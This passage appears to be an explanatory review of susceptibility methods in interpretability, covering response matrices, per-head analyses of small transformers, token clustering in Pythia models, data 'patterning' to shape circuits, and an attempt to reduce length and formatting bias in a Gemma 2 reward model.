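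The result lets researchers estimate the response to new data without training on it, because all the draws come from the original model. Like any derivative, it holds only for small changes. In the example, it predicts that the average falls by 0.2 for h = 0.1, and the actual fall is 0.197. For h = 1, it predicts a fall of 2, but the average falls by only 0.96.

### One token and one head

To study one part of a model, Baker and colleagues use the rise in loss when only that part's weights vary. The average of this observable, multiplied by nβ, is the part's weight-refined LLC estimate. The shift in the data can also be as narrow as a single token y after a context x. If ℓ is the loss on that token, the *per-token susceptibility* of part C is

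χ = −Cov(φ_C, ℓ − L).

The response to any larger body of text is the average of the responses to its tokens.

A negative value means that changes to the head that raise the model's overall loss tend to raise its loss on this token even more. Baker and colleagues describe the head as *expressing* the token when the value is negative and *suppressing* it when the value is positive. "Suppressing" can be too strong, because a positive value may only mean that the head helps predict this token less than it helps predict the average token. Suppose tokens A and B are equally common, and the walk either leaves a head alone or damages it, with equal probability. The damage raises A's loss by 3 and B's by 1, so the overall loss rises by 2. The susceptibilities are −0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The head counts as suppressing B, although damaging the head makes B harder to predict.

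### The response matrix of a small language model

These numbers form a *response matrix*, with one row per token and one column per head. Baker and colleagues computed it for the two-layer language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five training stages. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the pattern across heads that accounts for the most variation between tokens, then the perpendicular pattern that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

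The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. All heads shared it, with positive values for word endings and negative ones for word starts and spaces. Baker and colleagues conclude that the model has learned to divide text into words. But part of this component may come from the estimator, which averages φΔL over walks that vary one head and averages ΔL separately, over a walk that varies all the weights. This second average is the same for every head, so it adds a common pattern to all the columns.

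The second component is more convincing, although it accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4% of the variance. It separated the heads of the induction circuit, which earlier work had identified by other means, from all the others. In the first layer these were two previous-token heads and a head that attends to the current token, and in the second layer they were the two induction heads. Eight heads can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so a match in both layers is unlikely to be chance. The separation also appeared in three more models trained from different seeds. Among the tokens, the component contrasted word endings with the kind of repeated patterns that induction heads complete.

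The third component was less clear. Three of the five heads with positive weights were known from ablations to help predict closing brackets.

### Plotting the responses over training

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same model through training. They represented each of 260,000 tokens by its 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and plotted them with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together when reducing many dimensions to two or three. The plot is long and thin, like a snake, because the first component accounts for so much of the variance. They compare its changing shape to the development of an embryo.

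Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, when the induction heads formed, the snake thickened and the repeated patterns moved to one side of it. UMAP can distort distances, so the underlying numbers are better evidence than the picture. The second component's share of the variance among the repeated patterns rose from 2.3% to 6.4% over this period.

The plot also showed an unexpected fin on the snake's back, formed by spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces. Those further out on the fin followed longer runs of spaces. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed a way of counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads. They found a fin in all four seeds and checked that it didn't depend on UMAP's settings, but they don't explain the mechanism. A head that averages over recent tokens would also respond more strongly after a longer run of spaces, so the model may not be counting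 at all. Testing the model's predictions after runs of, say, 19 and 20 spaces could help distinguish counting from averaging.

### Clusters of similar responses

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the larger Pythia-14M to look for groups of tokens without relying on a plot. They first removed the variation common to all heads, which should also remove most of the shared pattern the estimator may add. Then they linked each of 780,000 tokens to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with low *conductance*, roughly the share of a group's links that lead outside it. If a group's members have 100 link ends and 10 belong to links that leave the group, the conductance is 0.1.

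The search found 510 clusters that the researchers could interpret, including words that start a sentence, exponents in formulas and opening brackets after a function's name. Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by patterns in the data, reasoning that if two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, the model's parts should respond to them similarly.

Some clusters contain only one token, such as "(", and these are weaker evidence of learned structure. Every susceptibility in such a cluster measures changes in the loss on the same token. That loss always depends on the same row of the output matrix, and this alone could make the susceptibilities similar. Clusters that separate different uses of one token are stronger evidence. For example, full stops in decimal numbers and at the ends of sentences fell into different clusters, as did slashes in divisions, dates and web addresses.

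Half of the clusters matched a sparse autoencoder feature from Pythia-70M. This is encouraging because one method starts from changes to the weights and the other from activations. But single-token features can arise even in random networks, so matches for single-token clusters are weak evidence of learned structure. Gordon and colleagues found that the clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

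### Choosing data to produce a structure

A response matrix predicts how a small change in the data changes the observables. *Patterning* reverses this and asks which change in the data would produce a desired change in the observables. If χ is the matrix with one row per observable and one column per kind of data, then

dμ = χ dh and dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where dh is the change in the weight given to each kind of data, dμ the change in the observables, and χ⁺ the *pseudo-inverse* of χ. When several changes in the data would work, the pseudo-inverse gives the smallest.

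Suppose an observable rises by 3 for each unit of extra weight on code and by 4 for each unit on legal text. Adding ⅓ to code alone would raise it by 1, but the smallest change that does so adds 0.12 to code and 0.16 to legal text, since 3 · 0.12 + 4 · 0.16 = 1. If the rates were 0.03 and 0.04, the required changes would be a hundred times larger. Errors in the estimated rates would then matter much more, and the prediction might no longer hold for changes that large.

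*Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) first used this to control the induction circuit in the small language model. Giving more weight to the tokens that the second component links to the circuit made it form earlier, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. Training on more or fewer repeated patterns should have the same effect, so a fair test of the method would compare it with counting such patterns.

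In their second experiment, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to classify strings of brackets using examples that two rules fit equally well. One rule requires properly nested brackets, while the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so only the second rule accepts ")(". Since the Bayesian learner favours the solution with the lower LLC when losses are equal, they looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of the unwanted solution more than that of the wanted one. These were strings that were almost properly nested or had almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Retraining with different weights on such strings changed the proportion of models that learned each rule.

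By changing the training data, researchers also limited the spacing fin's growth and produced a similar fin for brackets and other delimiters. This shows that the fin depends on the data, but not whether the model counts spaces.

### Debiasing a reward model

The largest test of patterning so far is on a *reward model*, which scores responses so that developers can train a chatbot to produce better ones. Reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of responses, and often come to favour long or heavily formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to reduce this bias in a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B without collecting new data.

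The researchers used RM-Bench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect responses in different styles. The correct response is longer or more formatted than the incorrect one in Easy pairs, and the reverse is true in Hard pairs. They trained the model once and estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. They then solved for weights that should make the model worse on Easy pairs and better on Hard ones, and retrained it with those weights. A second version used fifteen targets, one for each difficulty level in each of five subject areas. The table gives average accuracy over five seeds, in percent.

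| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The three-target version gained 14.2 points on Hard pairs, with a standard error of 1.2, and lost 14.0 on Easy ones. The gap between the two shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied less on style, but it didn't become better at recognising correct answers overall. The fifteen-target version gained 1.7 points on RM-Bench overall, but the targets came from RM-Bench. It lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2, which supplied no targets.

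The closest published alternative is SteerRM, which uses sparse autoencoders and needs no retraining. In its main configuration, SteerRM gained 10.3 points on Hard pairs, lost 5.5 on Easy ones and gained 1.6 overall, almost the same changes as the fifteen-target version. Its best reported gain on Hard pairs was 13.2 points. Those figures come from a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, so they can't show which method is better. The main comparison also doesn't include a simple alternative, such as giving less weight to pairs in which people preferred the longer response.

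One advantage of patterning is that researchers can inspect the data weights. The three-target version did badly on safety questions that a model ought to answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of this to a small class of training pairs and confirmed it with an ablation, which led them to use fifteen targets. The weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced the bias in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly in Llama 3.1 8B, so they seem to capture something about the data that doesn't depend on one network. But the observables in this test were benchmark losses, not measurements of heads or circuits, so its success doesn't show that patterning can build a chosen internal structure in a large model.

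### Cost, scale and the local posterior

Computing susceptibilities for separate parts is expensive because each part needs its own random walks. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 on a single checkpoint of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and 384 attention heads. Covering 29 checkpoints of this model, as they did for the small model, would cost about $145,000. They expect that sampling fewer heads would reduce the cost.

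Most of the evidence about internal structure comes from much smaller models, and Baker and colleagues don't expect principal components alone to reveal interesting structure in large ones. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) also applies the method to a small reinforcement learning agent, which searches for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The susceptibilities kept changing after the agent's behaviour had almost stopped changing. Daniel Murfet is an author of all the susceptibility studies described so far, so independent replications would be valuable.

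More seriously, a susceptibility depends on the local posterior. It predicts how a change in the data would shift an average over nearby weights, not where training on the changed data would lead. It also depends on the sampler's settings, as LLC estimates do. Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 and a localisation strength of 300, so the pull towards the checkpoint outweighs the loss in any direction with a curvature below 10. They acknowledge that how these settings affect the estimates is poorly understood.

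Retraining is the best check on whether the predictions hold anyway. Besides the patterning experiments, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) tested a prediction this way in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*. Their transformer learned to generate 16 × 16 grids in which a connected cluster of occupied sites reaches from bottom to top. The susceptibilities suggested that the model would learn this connection more easily from sparsely filled grids. When they retrained it, it learned faster from data with more sparse grids and slower from data with more dense ones. The prediction could have been right by luck, since there were only two likely outcomes.

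### Whether two checkpoints are in the same state

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, studied whether responses show when two separately trained models have reached the same stage. Truong changed the optimiser instead of the data, tripling the weight decay for 200 steps. Training then continued, and the response was the difference in test loss after 500 steps between this run and an otherwise identical one. A susceptibility is instead computed from an average over nearby weights and usually concerns one part of the model.

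Truong treats similar responses as evidence that two checkpoints are in the same state. The paper objects when researchers instead measure properties that help to predict the response and assume that checkpoints with similar properties are equivalent.

The experiments used one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 97. Differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the relevant variance in the response, and random variation between repeated continuations accounted for the rest. The share from differences between checkpoints fell to 53% after 2,000 steps. Fifteen measurements of the weights, activations and gradients helped predict how a checkpoint's response differed from the average for its run. Truong used these measurements to match checkpoints from different runs. The matched checkpoints' responses were 16.1% closer than when the matching used only the weight norm and the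 losses. But when Truong shuffled the additional information in the measurements between runs, 30% of the shuffled versions did at least as well.

Truong argues that an insensitive test is unlikely to explain the result, because the test detected an artificial signal added to the measurements. However, it did so reliably only when the added signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one already in the measurements. The experiment therefore rules out a strong signal that carries over between runs, but it could easily have missed a weak one.

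The fifteen measurements didn't include susceptibilities, so the result isn't direct evidence against them. It is still a reason for caution about the embryology study, because the plots for its four seeds look alike but the models might still respond differently to further training. Researchers could test this by taking pairs of checkpoints with similar susceptibilities, training them further on the same altered data, and checking whether the two checkpoints in each pair respond more alike than those in pairs matched only by loss.
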